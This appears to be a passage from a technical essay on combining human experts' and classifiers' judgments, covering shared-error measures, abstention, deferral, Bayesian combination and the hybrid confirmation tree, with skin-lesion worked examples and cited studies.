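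Kappa is a poor warning of shared mistakes here. It is only 0.16 in this example, which looks close to independence, but Klein and colleagues point out that the mismatch between two judges' accuracies limits how high their error consistency can go. Even if the expert were wrong on all 50 of the classifier's mistakes, kappa would reach only 0.22. The copy probability also depends on which judge we treat as the leader. If the expert leads, the classifier copies 12% of the time. If the classifier leads, the expert copies 53% of the time and is right less than half the time on the rest. Both descriptions fit the same four numbers, so we can't tell from them who influenced whom, or whether anyone did.

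The rule's reliability depends on how often the expert agrees with the classifier's wrong answers, which overall accuracy does not reveal. If a classifier with 95% accuracy and an expert with 70% accuracy share 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases instead of 40, they agree on 67% of cases instead of 73%, and the error rate among agreed answers drops from 5.5% to 1.5%. Berger, Andersen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *In search for complementarity*, using data on deepfakes, repeat offending and skin tumours. With highly skilled humans, the confirmation tree could beat both the algorithm and a human-only version, which they attribute to skilled experts disagreeing with the algorithm on the right cases.

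### How far people and image classifiers err together

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether neural networks recognise objects the way people do. They compared published answers from people, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories, with answers from 16 standard image-recognition networks. In one set of 1,280 images, each object had the surface texture of another. On these images, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. Networks resembled each other far more closely, with a kappa of 0.793 for the closest pair in the study.

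Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks probably use very different strategies from people. This made the networks disappointing as models of human vision, but it helps a consensus rule, because a network that fails on different images from the expert is a better check than a second human. Some of the gap may come from differences in accuracy, however. On black silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%. A pair with those accuracies cannot have a kappa above 0.56, while two equally accurate people can reach 1.

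Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later and larger comparison of 52 models with people on images with 17 kinds of distortion. They recalculated each kappa on many random resamples of the trials to see how much it varied. People were still more consistent with each other than with the models, but the uncertainty was too large to separate any model from its neighbours in the ranking. In simulations, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.5 was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases, and they advise collecting at least 1,000. A hospital that estimates kappa from a hundred lesions will learn very little about whether the true value is 0.1 or 0.4, a difference that greatly affects how accurate the classifier is when it and the expert agree.

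Newer models' errors correlate more with people's than ResNet-50's did in 2020. *LAION-C* (2025), a test that uses heavily distorted images, found kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models. Athreya and Malladi compared 45 models with the ten original observers on 80 of the silhouettes. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.489, ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. Four commercial models matched or exceeded that average. Claude Opus 4.6 was highest at 0.589, followed by three versions of GPT-5. At that level of dependence, Claude Opus 4.6 and a typical observer would both be wrong on about 17% of the silhouettes, compared with 6% if their errors were independent.

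All four models also gave the most common human answer more often than the right one. Claude Opus 4.6 named the correct object in 62 of the 80 silhouettes and matched the most common human answer in 65. The margin is tiny, and 80 images are far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend. Still, the result shows how a model can look reliable to the people checking it partly because it makes the same mistakes they do.

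Better models do not always err more like people. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the observers, 30 had a lower kappa with the observers than the observers had with each other. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both released after 4.6, scored 0.329 and 0.389. When a hospital updates its classifier, a match with the human expert may therefore become stronger or weaker evidence that the answer is right, even if the new version is no less accurate.

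Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted distorted images by how difficult people found them. On the most distorted images, where people did no better than chance, even people were largely inconsistent with one another. This fits the earlier point about difficulty, because when all the images are equally impossible to classify, differences in difficulty can no longer lead people to make errors on the same ones.

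They also measured how often two judges who are both wrong choose the same wrong label. On moderately distorted images, several models came close to the rate for two people, although their overall error consistency remained lower. So when the expert and the model are both wrong, the model's answer is sometimes little more likely than a second person's to differ from the expert's and reveal the mistake.

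### Dependence in real decisions

Most of these experiments used ordinary observers and artificially distorted pictures, so their kappas may not apply to dermatologists and skin lesions. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) used a more practical task, detecting synthetic images that someone might present as legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between whether people were right and whether a model was right ranged from 0.26 to 0.34 for four models that take both images and text. The correlation between models was higher, at 0.66 to 0.84. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that language models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

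For two equally accurate judges, this correlation equals kappa. If the expert and the classifier are each right 80% of the time, and the correlation is 0.3, the answers they agree on are right 88.7% of the time. That is better than either alone, but well below the 94.1% expected if their errors were independent.

Berger and colleagues measured dependence in the six data sets on which they tested the hybrid confirmation tree. Dermatologists judged two sets of 100 skin images. Other participants judged deepfake videos, predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, or forecast geopolitical events in two projects. For each person, the researchers calculated the average kappa with everyone else who judged the same cases, and the kappa with the machine. Agreement exceeded chance in both comparisons. In five of the six data sets, people agreed more with each other than with the machine, which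 helps explain why replacing one of three human voters with a machine improved accuracy in their tests.

The gap varied widely. The median difference between the two kappas was 0.09 for deepfakes but 0.704 for the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, one of the forecasting projects. For rearrest, the order was reversed, and people agreed more with the machine by 0.034.

Some of this gap may reflect how the researchers calculated kappa. Berger and colleagues describe their measured kappas as correlations between decisions, which suggests they used the label version. In that version, a machine that is more accurate than people tends to have a higher kappa with them than they have with each other, even if all errors are independent. The machines in these data sets were more accurate than the average person, so the label version would have favored the human-machine kappas, yet the human-human kappas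 were higher. If the researchers used the error version instead, the difference in accuracy would have lowered the human-machine kappas, and part of the gap would not reflect whose mistakes coincide.

Differences in information are another possible explanation. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, people could read newspaper articles as well as past data, while the machine was a statistical model of time series. The same articles could easily mislead many people in the same way, but not the machine. For rearrest, the machine was a simple formula based on the defendant's age and number of earlier crimes. If people reading the case files relied mainly on those two facts, as they well might, the formula would have reproduced their reasoning, including its mistakes.

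## Is consensus better than letting an unsure classifier abstain?

A consensus rule requires an expert to read every case. The classifier already reports its confidence with each label. If its high-confidence answers are reliably right, a clinic could accept them and send only the others to the expert.

### Chow's rule and the risk-coverage curve

Under Chow's rule, a classifier answers only if its confidence is at least 1 − *c*, where *c* is the loss from abstaining and an error has a loss of 1. An answer with a probability *p* of being right has an average loss of 1 − *p*, so answering is at least as good as abstaining when *p* is at least 1 − *c*.

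For two labels, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule in terms of the probability of one label, such as "malignant". The classifier answers "malignant" when that probability is above 1 − *c* and "benign" when it is below *c*, and abstains in between. If *c* is 0.2, it abstains between 20% and 80%. If *c* is above 0.5, it never abstains, because even a coin toss has a lower expected loss than abstaining. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version for many labels in which *c* can differ from case to case, so a clinic could set it lower on days when a dermatologist is free.

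Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known, but in practice a classifier only estimates them. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule did poorly when those estimates were far off.

A clinic that can't estimate *c* can compare thresholds on a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted answers against coverage. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the figures for such a curve from a model that assigned each of 10,000 hospital stays to one of twelve care pathways.

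| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

Abstention can therefore make even a poor model reliable, but in this case only on about 90 of the 10,000 stays.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with an ideal in which the classifier ranks all its right answers above all its wrong ones. A classifier with accuracy *a* could then accept a share *a* of the cases without error. At any higher coverage *k*, its accuracy would be *a*/*k*. Under this ideal, the hospital model would have made no errors up to 34.8% coverage, but more than a third of the answers it actually accepted at 23% coverage were wrong. No real classifier can be expected to reach the ideal, because some cases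 are ambiguous and even a perfect estimate of their probabilities would not show which answers are wrong.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule puts a fixed price on an unanswered case. If an expert takes the case over, however, the price depends on how likely the expert is to get it wrong. Mozannar and Sontag's rule therefore compares the classifier's chance of being right with the expert's. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, add a cost for asking. They study small models that pass cases to larger ones, but the mathematics is the same for a human. The best rule defers when

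P(expert right | *x*) − P(classifier right | *x*) > *c*,

where *x* is the classifier's input and *c* is now the cost of the expert's time, on a scale where an error costs 1. If the expert is 85% likely to be right about a lesion and the classifier 60%, asking is worthwhile as long as it costs less than a quarter of an error.

The rule needs an estimate of the expert's accuracy on each kind of case, which is hard to get. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the classifier's confidence is enough by itself if ranking cases by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by the classifier's advantage over the expert. This condition holds when the expert is equally accurate on every case, because the advantage then rises and falls with the classifier's chance of being right.

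Abstaining whenever the classifier is unsure can fail when the expert is a specialist. Suppose the classifier is right 60% of the time on 300 hard lesions, while the expert is right 95% of the time on half of them and 50% on the other half. With a confidence threshold, the clinic would hand all 300 to the expert and get about 218 right answers. If it handed over only the 150 that suit the expert and used the classifier for the rest, it would get about 233 right with half the expert readings. Confidence is also a poor guide when some labels are close to random. The classifier is rightly unsure about those cases, but the expert is too, so handing them over doesn't help.

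Developers can also run into problems if they train the classifier before considering the expert. In an example by Mozannar and Sontag, the expert handles the larger of two groups of patients perfectly, and the classifier is too simple to fit both groups at once. Trained alone, the classifier compromises between the groups and fits neither, but if developers train it together with the rule for handing over cases, they can fit it to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. They can't specialise a classifier this way for a consensus rule, because the rule needs a usable answer from both the classifier and the expert on every case.

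### Easy and hard lesions

Suppose 700 of 1,000 lesions are easy and 300 are hard. The classifier is right on 97% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, and its confidence separates the two groups perfectly. The expert is right on 85% of the lesions in each group. There are two possible labels, and the classifier's errors are independent of the expert's within each group.

With any *c* between 0.03 and 0.40, Chow's rule accepts the classifier's answers on the 700 easy lesions and abstains on the hard ones. Of the accepted answers, 679 (97.0%) are right, and no human has read any of those 700 lesions. Under the consensus rule, the expert reads all 1,000.

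| Outcome | Easy (700) | Hard (300) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 577 | 153 | 730 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| Only the classifier right | 102 | 27 | 129 |
| Only the expert right | 18 | 102 | 120 |

The expert and the classifier agree on 751 lesions, and 97.2% of those answers are right. Consensus and abstention each let through about 21 errors. Consensus accepts 51 more correct answers but requires 1,000 human readings.

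Consensus looks better at equal coverage. To accept 751 answers, the abstaining classifier would have to include 51 hard lesions, and its accuracy would drop to 94.5%, 2.7 points below consensus. But a clinic would be unlikely to pay for 1,000 readings to gain that much accuracy if it could use the readings on the hard lesions instead.

The comparison changes little when someone also has to decide the remaining cases. If the expert reads the 300 hard lesions, 255 of those answers are right, bringing the total to 934 right answers with 300 expert readings. Under the consensus rule, a second expert with the same accuracy could break the tie on the 249 disputed lesions. If that expert's errors are also independent, the total is about 942 right answers with 1,249 expert readings.

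Most of the effort that consensus requires is wasted on the easy lesions, where the classifier is much more accurate than the expert. The two disagree on 120 of these lesions, and in 102 of those disagreements the classifier is right and the expert is wrong.

### When confidence is a poor guide

All of this depends on the classifier's confidence being low on hard lesions and high on easy ones. Suppose instead that it is confident about 100 of the hard lesions and unsure about 100 of the easy ones. It still accepts 700 answers, but only 91.7% of them are right. If its confidence is unrelated to difficulty, 85.9% are right, the same as its accuracy on all lesions. The consensus rule doesn't use the confidence score, so its accuracy stays at 97.2%, which is clearly better than abstaining in both cases.

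Developers often rescale bad confidence scores, for example by turning every 99% into 90%. This can bring the scores closer to the classifier's actual accuracy, which helps a clinic that sets its threshold by Chow's rule. But Rabanser and Papernot show that rescaling does little to improve the curve of accuracy against coverage. The curve depends on how the cases are ranked, and a rescaling that keeps higher scores higher doesn't change the ranking. To improve the curve, developers need a score that ranks the cases differently, such as one based on several separately trained models.

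A classifier can also stay confident after the data have changed. Suppose a clinic buys a new camera, and the classifier's accuracy on the easy lesions falls from 97% to 80% while its confidence stays the same. Under abstention, it still accepts 700 of 1,000 answers, but now 140 of them are wrong instead of 21. Because coverage remains at 70%, the clinic gets no warning. Under consensus, if the new camera doesn't affect the expert, accuracy given agreement falls only from 97.2% to 94.2%. Disagreements also rise from 249 to 332 in 1,000, which may alert the clinic to the problem.

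Doku found a milder case of this with film ratings. A model trained on earlier ratings predicted later ones, and its confidence depended on how many ratings it had for the user and the film. Leaving out the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but leaving out 25% raised it to 1.035, which is worse than not abstaining. The model was confident about users with many old ratings, even when their tastes had since changed. A score based on how much five versions of the model disagreed worked much better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001. When the problem was missing data rather than change over time, as with users who had no earlier ratings, even the rating count reduced the error steadily. Doku also proves when a higher threshold can be relied on to help: no band of confidence can be more accurate, on average, than everything above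 it. Anyone with checked cases can test this by sorting them into bands.

Another reason to prefer consensus is that the expert may know things the classifier doesn't, such as whether a mole has grown. No confidence threshold can separate two lesions that look the same in a photograph. In the best case, this extra information would mean that the expert and the classifier are never wrong about the same lesion. With the same overall accuracies as before, they would then agree on 709 lesions and be right about all of them, while the abstaining classifier would still make 21 errors on the 700 it answers.

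Deferral can't make full use of an expert who has information the classifier lacks, because the choice of who answers is made before the expert has said anything. Suppose the classifier is 80% accurate on lesions that look a certain way. The expert is right 95% of the time when the patient remembers how the lesion has changed and 55% of the time when the patient doesn't. If half of the patients remember, the expert is right 75% of the time on average, so the best rule based on the photograph alone leaves all of these cases to the classifier. A rule that could also use whether the patient remembers would send the patients who do to the expert, and the overall accuracy would be 87.5%. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that this loss can't in general be avoided when the deferral rule lacks the human's information.

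A clinic may also need more than 97% of accepted answers to be right. In the worked example, raising the confidence threshold wouldn't help, because all the easy lesions have the same score. If the expert also reads the easy lesions and the clinic accepts only the answers on which the expert and classifier agree, 99.5% of accepted answers are right. This takes 700 expert readings and leaves 580 accepted answers.

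### Combining the expert's label with the classifier's probabilities

A basic consensus rule treats all matches alike, but an agreed answer in the worked example is 99.5% likely to be right on an easy lesion and only 89.5% on a hard one. Deferral wastes information too, since it uses only one of the two judgments on each case. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, use both. If the human's answer is *i*, they calculate the probability that the true label is *j* as

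P(*j* | human says *i*, classifier) = φ<sub>*ij*</sub> *m*<sub>*j*</sub> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> φ<sub>*ik*</sub> *m*<sub>*k*</sub>.

Here *m*<sub>*j*</sub> is the classifier's probability for label *j*, corrected for overconfidence, and φ<sub>*ij*</sub> is how often the human says *i* when the truth is *j*. The formula is Bayes' rule again, and it assumes that for a given true label, the human's answer doesn't depend on the classifier's probabilities.

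Suppose the classifier gives a lesion a 60% chance of being malignant and an expert with 85% accuracy on both kinds of lesion calls it benign. The odds of malignancy fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.15/0.85, or about 0.26, so the chance of malignancy is 21% and the combined answer is "benign". If the classifier had given a 95% chance, the combined chance would be 77% and the answer would be "malignant". When the classifier and this expert disagree, the combined answer matches the classifier's only if the classifier's confidence is above 85%.

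With two labels, then, combination gives the same answers as deferral if the expert is equally accurate throughout. It also gets 934 of the 1,000 lesions right, but the expert has to read all of them. Unlike deferral alone, it provides a probability for each answer, and it can gain accuracy if the expert's two kinds of answer differ in reliability. An expert who hardly ever raises a false alarm should be able to overrule the classifier with "malignant" but not with "benign". A deferral rule can't make that distinction, because it chooses between the classifier and the expert before the expert answers.

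Combining a human's answer with a classifier's has more to offer when there are more possible labels. On photographs from ten categories, Kerrigan and colleagues report error rates of 4.62% for a human, 6.10% for a classifier and 2.85% for the combination. On deliberately distorted images from 16 categories, the rates were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%. In one distorted image of a bear, the human saw a dog, but the classifier gave "bear" a probability of 78% and the combination still gave it 74%. As few as ten labelled examples were enough to fit the method. The results don't show how much of this improvement a good deferral rule would have achieved with fewer human readings.

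*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows the limits of deferral. There are four equally common labels, 0 to 3. The classifier has one clue, such as the patient's vital signs, which shows only whether the label is in {0, 2} or {1, 3}. The expert has another, such as the patient's account of the illness, which shows only whether it is in {0, 1} or {2, 3}. Each has to guess between two labels and is right half the time. No deferral rule can therefore exceed 50% accuracy, even though the two clues together always identify the label.

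In this example, a consensus rule accepts only correct answers, because the classifier's two candidates and the expert's two candidates share only the true label. But if both guess at random between their candidates, they agree in only a quarter of cases. The formula of Kerrigan and colleagues would get every case right. Suppose the true label is 2, the classifier splits its probability between 0 and 2, and the expert says 3. The expert says 3 only when the truth is 2 or 3, so the formula gives 2. The formula can therefore be right even when the expert's answer and the classifier's own guess are both wrong.

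### What a combination gets wrong

The combined probabilities can be less trustworthy than they look. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given an 80% chance turn out to be right. Nalisnick and colleagues examine whether combined probabilities stay calibrated within groups of similar cases, such as lesions the classifier treats as similar or patients whose histories seem similar to the doctor. They study two common ways of combining judgments, the formula above and a second model trained on the human's label and the classifier's probabilities. Both can keep the result calibrated within the classifier's groups, but in general neither keeps it calibrated within the human's groups.

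The combined probability can be wrong for groups of patients that only the human can tell apart, because the human gives only a label. A dermatologist might say "malignant" about one group with good reason to be 90% sure and about another with reason to be only 60% sure. If the classifier can't tell the two groups apart either, the combination gives both the same probability, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. In a simulation of the second method, the average gap between stated and actual probabilities was zero for groups the classifier could distinguish. For groups the human could distinguish, it was 0.09 when the two had overlapping information and 0.14 when they had separate information. Asking dermatologists how sure they are would help only if their confidence were higher when they were right. In the melanoma study by Maron and colleagues, it was hardly lower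 when they and the classifier were both wrong than when both were right.

The formula can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a classifier has used all the information in a photograph of a lesion and correctly puts the chance of malignancy at 80%. If the expert has only the same photograph, their agreement adds no information, and the chance remains 80%. But for an expert with 85% accuracy, the formula would raise it to 96%.

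Nalisnick and colleagues found signs of this in the data on distorted images that Kerrigan and colleagues had used. They adjusted one classifier to be better or worse calibrated and combined each version with the human labels. The most accurate combination used a version whose confidence was off by 0.22 on average, and at least three better-calibrated versions gave worse results. They also tested classifiers on skin lesions, with other models standing in for the humans. When the simulated human had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated classifier gave the most accurate combination. When the simulated human had the same images as the classifier, the worst-calibrated one did. A dermatologist who examines the patient in person probably falls between these two cases.

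### Asking a human only in the middle band

With a double threshold, a clinic accepts the classifier's answer when the predicted probability of malignancy is very low or very high, and a human reads the lesions in between. Breast screening researchers call a similar arrangement decision referral.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) works out where the two thresholds should be. If the human is always right and the probability *p* is calibrated, a human reading prevents an error with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. Readings are therefore most valuable when *p* is closest to 50%, and a clinic with a limited budget should widen the band from there until the budget runs out. This assumes that both kinds of error matter equally. If a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, the band should extend to lower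 values of *p*.

An expert who makes mistakes narrows the range of probabilities in which handing over a lesion helps. If the expert is right 85% of the time, a reading raises expected accuracy by 0.85 minus the classifier's confidence in its own best label, so handing over a lesion with a probability below 15% or above 85% would make the final answer less accurate on average.

The savings in human review can be large if few cases have middling scores. Muric and Minton applied their method to a system that decides whether two database records describe the same thing. They estimated that sending under 3% of pairs to a human would give an F1 score above 0.985. F1 combines the share of reported matches that are real with the share of real matches found. They had no true labels for these pairs, so the estimate assumes that the system's probabilities are accurate and that reviewers make no mistakes.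 In simulations with less decisive scores, the best F1 with 20% of cases under review was about 0.93, and further readings added less and less.

With more than two labels, there is no single middle band. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of one. The method measures how low a probability the classifier gave the true label on cases with known labels, then chooses a cutoff that the true label would pass in, say, 90% of cases. For each new case, it keeps every label that passes. If only one label is left, the system accepts it. If there are several, it sends the case to the expert who has been best at telling those labels apart. A lesion that could be melanoma or actinic keratosis might therefore go to a different dermatologist from one that could be melanoma or a harmless mole.

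This reduces preparation as well as readings. In a test on skin lesions with simulated experts, Bary and colleagues needed 840 answers from each expert, while the trained deferral methods they compared theirs with used 8,000. Their method was more accurate with two of the three classifiers. The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so the answers accepted without a human can be less accurate than that. If the sets miss the true label for 100 of 1,000 lesions, and all 100 are among 500 lesions with a single remaining label, then a fifth of the answers accepted without a human are wrong.

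A double threshold also combines well with a consensus rule. In the worked example, the classifier could decide the 700 easy lesions alone, while the hard ones go to an expert and, if the expert disagrees with the classifier, to a second expert. This gives about 942 right answers, as many as using the same procedure for all 1,000 lesions, because two experts with 85% accuracy can't improve on the classifier's 97% on easy lesions. It also reduces the number of expert readings from 1,249 to 429.

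With abstention, nobody checks the classifier's confident answers any more, so a change like the new camera would again go unnoticed. Having an expert read a random sample of those cases would help. The expert would disagree with the classifier on about 17 of every 100 easy lesions before the change, nearly always because the expert was wrong, and on 29 after it.

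## Is consensus better than always preferring the human?

A clinic that pays an expert to read every lesion could replace consensus with the human-preferred rule, which settles every case with one reading and leaves a person in charge. However, the rule can't make the answers more accurate than the expert's.

### Why the human-preferred rule changes no answer

If the rule accepts the shared answer when the expert and the classifier agree, and the expert's answer when they differ, the final answer is always the expert's. The classifier therefore never changes the result, whatever the number of labels, the accuracy of either one or the pattern of shared mistakes. This assumes only that the expert doesn't change an answer after seeing the classifier's.

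Disagreement from the classifier still shows which of the expert's answers are more doubtful, but this helps only if someone acts on it. Suppose that in the worked example, where both are right 80% of the time, the clinic can afford 320 biopsies, and a biopsy always gives the right answer. If it biopsies the 320 disputed lesions, it gets 960 of 1,000 answers right instead of the expert's 800, missing only the 40 that the expert and the classifier both got wrong. If it biopsies 320 lesions at random and uses the expert's answers for the rest, it gets about 864 right.

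A consensus rule's accuracy can differ from the expert's only if something other than the expert's first answer settles at least some of the disputes. The rule's gain over the expert is the share of cases in which it rightly follows the classifier against the expert, minus the share in which it wrongly does so. Its gain over the classifier is the same calculation with the roles reversed. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that, with two labels, a rule that keeps agreed answers is more accurate than both the expert and the classifier exactly when both gains are positive. The human-preferred rule never follows the classifier against the expert, so its gain over the expert is always zero.

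### Who is right when they differ

With two labels, exactly one party is right in every disagreement. If their errors are independent, the share of disagreements in which the expert is right is

*p*<sub>E</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>) / [*p*<sub>E</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>) + (1 − *p*<sub>E</sub>)*p*<sub>C</sub>].

Suppose the expert is right 80% of the time and the classifier 85%. The expert alone is right in 0.8 × 0.15 = 12% of cases, and the classifier alone in 0.2 × 0.85 = 17%. When they disagree, the expert is therefore right 12/29 = 41% of the time, and the classifier, with a lead of five points in overall accuracy, is right the other 59%.

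The more accurate party is right more often in disputes even if the errors are not independent. Cases that both get right add equally to both accuracies, so the difference in accuracy comes entirely from cases that only one gets right. In the example, that difference is 5% of cases. Shared mistakes reduce the number of disputes without changing the difference, which makes the disputes more one-sided. If both were wrong on 9% of cases instead of 3%, only the expert would be right on 6% and only the classifier on 11%, and the share of disputes in which the expert is right would fall to 35%.

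Campagner and colleagues collected counts from seven clinical studies in which clinicians first answered alone and then saw an AI's answer. The table uses only the clinicians' first answers. The last two columns are calculated from the counts.

| Task | Clinicians' accuracy | AI's accuracy | Disagreements | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 256 | 32% |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 1,510 | 32% |
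| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 931 | 43% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 507 | 44% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 97 | 52% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 1,154 | 55% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 2,572 | 58% |

If the clinician's and the AI's errors on the heart tracings had been independent, the clinician would have been right in 38% of disputes. The actual figure was 32%, so the two shared some mistakes. In five of the studies, all except those on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, the researchers simulated the AI, so its errors may not resemble those of a real product.

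Even in the most one-sided of these studies, the clinicians were right in about a third of the disputes. A rule that always favours the same party is wrong in every dispute where the other party is right, so it can never be more accurate than the party it favours. If the expert is 80% accurate and the classifier 85%, a judge who settled every dispute correctly would reach 97%, missing only the 3% of cases that both get wrong.

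Getting close to that limit is hard. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models on 3,957 questions, such as whether a planned action by an AI agent is unsafe. The human answer was the most common one among three online raters. Humans were right on 62.5% of questions and the model Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the humans were right on 12.7%, and only Claude Sonnet on 15.5%. Always choosing the correct answer when either gave it would have reached 78.0%. The researchers then tested policies for deciding whose answer to use, across 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even the best policy for each combination, picked after the fact, was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources alone.

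Others have had more success with confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, 2024) weights each judgment by its source's confidence, and reports that adding one or more machines to a human consistently improved the results. In the melanoma study by Maron and colleagues, when the classifier and the dermatologist disagreed, the classifier was on average about twice as confident when it was right as when the dermatologist was right. A confidence rule might therefore have settled many of those disagreements without a second dermatologist.

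### Reasons to prefer the human anyway

Accuracy treats all errors alike, but a less accurate expert may make less harmful ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 lesions are malignant. The expert misses 10 of them and raises 200 false alarms, which leaves 790 right answers. The classifier misses 50 and raises 100 false alarms, which leaves 850. If a missed cancer is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the expert's mistakes do less harm. However, the clinic can lower the classifier's threshold until it also misses few cancers, which weakens this argument for preferring the expert. A fair comparison would use a classifier whose threshold already accounts for the harm done by each kind of error.

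A clinic that worries about one kind of error can also settle disagreements by always choosing the same label, whoever gave it. Campagner and colleagues describe a rule that counts a case as positive if either the human or the AI does, and a stricter one that requires both. In the earlier example of 100,000 patients, 1% of whom had the condition, following the expert finds 800 of the 1,000 cases and raises 9,900 false alarms. Accepting a positive from either finds 960 cases and raises 18,810 false alarms, or about 56 extra false alarms for each extra case found. Requiring a positive from both finds 640 cases and raises 990 false alarms. Both rules let the classifier change decisions without a second expert, and which is better depends on how much harm a missed case does. Judged by the number of correct answers, the stricter rule would be better by a wide margin, even though it misses 360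 of the 1,000 sick patients.

An expert's private information is a better reason to let the expert overrule the classifier, at least sometimes. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's standard illustration from 1954, a formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict otherwise. Suppose the classifier is 85% accurate overall and the expert 80%, but the expert has such information in 50 of 1,000 cases. In those 50, the expert is right 48 times and the classifier 25. If the expert overrules the classifier only in these cases, accuracy rises to 87.3%. If the expert overrules it in every dispute, accuracy falls to the expert's own 80%.

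This works only if experts recognise real broken legs more often than they imagine them. Campagner and colleagues formally require that the AI be wrong in more than half of the cases where the final answer follows the human against it. A clinic can check this by having experts record their reason for each override and following up the cases later. In four of the seven studies, the clinicians' first answers would have failed this condition, because the AI was right in most disputes. They could have met it only by choosing which disputes to insist on.

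The third reason to prefer the human is accountability. Berger and colleagues write in *Beyond AI advice* that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can answer for a decision legally and ethically, and that the European AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. Under the human-preferred rule, one named dermatologist is responsible for each answer. But accountability requires only that some human approve the answer, so a second dermatologist who examines a disputed lesion and agrees with the classifier is just as accountable as the first.

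### The hybrid confirmation tree

The hybrid confirmation tree accepts the classifier's answer when a human expert agrees and has a second expert break the tie when they disagree. Andersen and colleagues introduced it in 2023 in *Confirmation trees* as a response to people's reluctance to let algorithms decide and to laws that may forbid it. On malignant skin lesions, the tree outperformed both human experts and the algorithm, and it needed far fewer human ratings than a strong human-only alternative.

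Berger and colleagues derive its accuracy in *The hybrid confirmation tree* for two labels, independent errors and two equally accurate experts. The final answer is right if the first expert and the classifier are both right, or if they differ and the second expert is right. Adding up these possibilities gives

accuracy of the tree = *p*<sub>E</sub>*p*<sub>C</sub> + *p*<sub>E</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>)*p*<sub>E</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>E</sub>)*p*<sub>C</sub>*p*<sub>E</sub>,

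which simplifies to

*p*<sub>E</sub>² + 2*p*<sub>E</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>E</sub>)*p*<sub>C</sub>.

The shorter form shows when the classifier matters. If both experts would be right, the final answer is right whatever label the classifier gives. If only one of them would be, the classifier's label decides the outcome. The expected number of human readings per case is 1 plus the chance of a dispute:

1 + *p*<sub>E</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>) + (1 − *p*<sub>E</sub>)*p*<sub>C</sub>.

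The natural comparison is a vote among three humans that stops early if the first two agree. The same formula gives its accuracy, with *p*<sub>E</sub> in place of *p*<sub>C</sub>, and it takes 2 + 2*p*<sub>E</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>E</sub>) readings on average.

| Expert | Classifier | Tree | Readings per case | Three-human vote | Readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 1.32 | 89.6% | 2.32 |
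| 75% | 85% | 88.1% | 1.33 | 84.4% | 2.38 |
| 70% | 90% | 86.8% | 1.34 | 78.4% | 2.42 |

In the first row, the tree is exactly as accurate as three humans and needs one fewer reading per case. In the second, it beats the experts, the human vote and the classifier. In the third, it is still much better than the humans but 3.2 points worse than the classifier alone.

The formula also shows that the tree's accuracy exceeds a single expert's by *p*<sub>E</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>E</sub>)(2*p*<sub>C</sub> − 1), which is positive whenever the classifier is right more than half the time. So a clinic that now follows one expert would gain accuracy from the tree even with a fairly poor classifier, as long as the errors are independent. The tree beats the three-human vote whenever the classifier is more accurate than an expert.

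Beating the classifier is harder. The tree departs from the classifier's label only when both experts contradict it, so it is more accurate than the classifier only if two experts who agree are more reliable than the classifier. By Condorcet's formula, two independent experts who are each right 75% of the time are right 90% of the time when they agree, which is better than an 85% classifier. If each expert is right 70% of the time, the figure falls to 84.5%, which is worse than a 90% classifier. Those experts would overrule the 90% classifier on 130 of 1,000 cases and be wrong on 81 of them.

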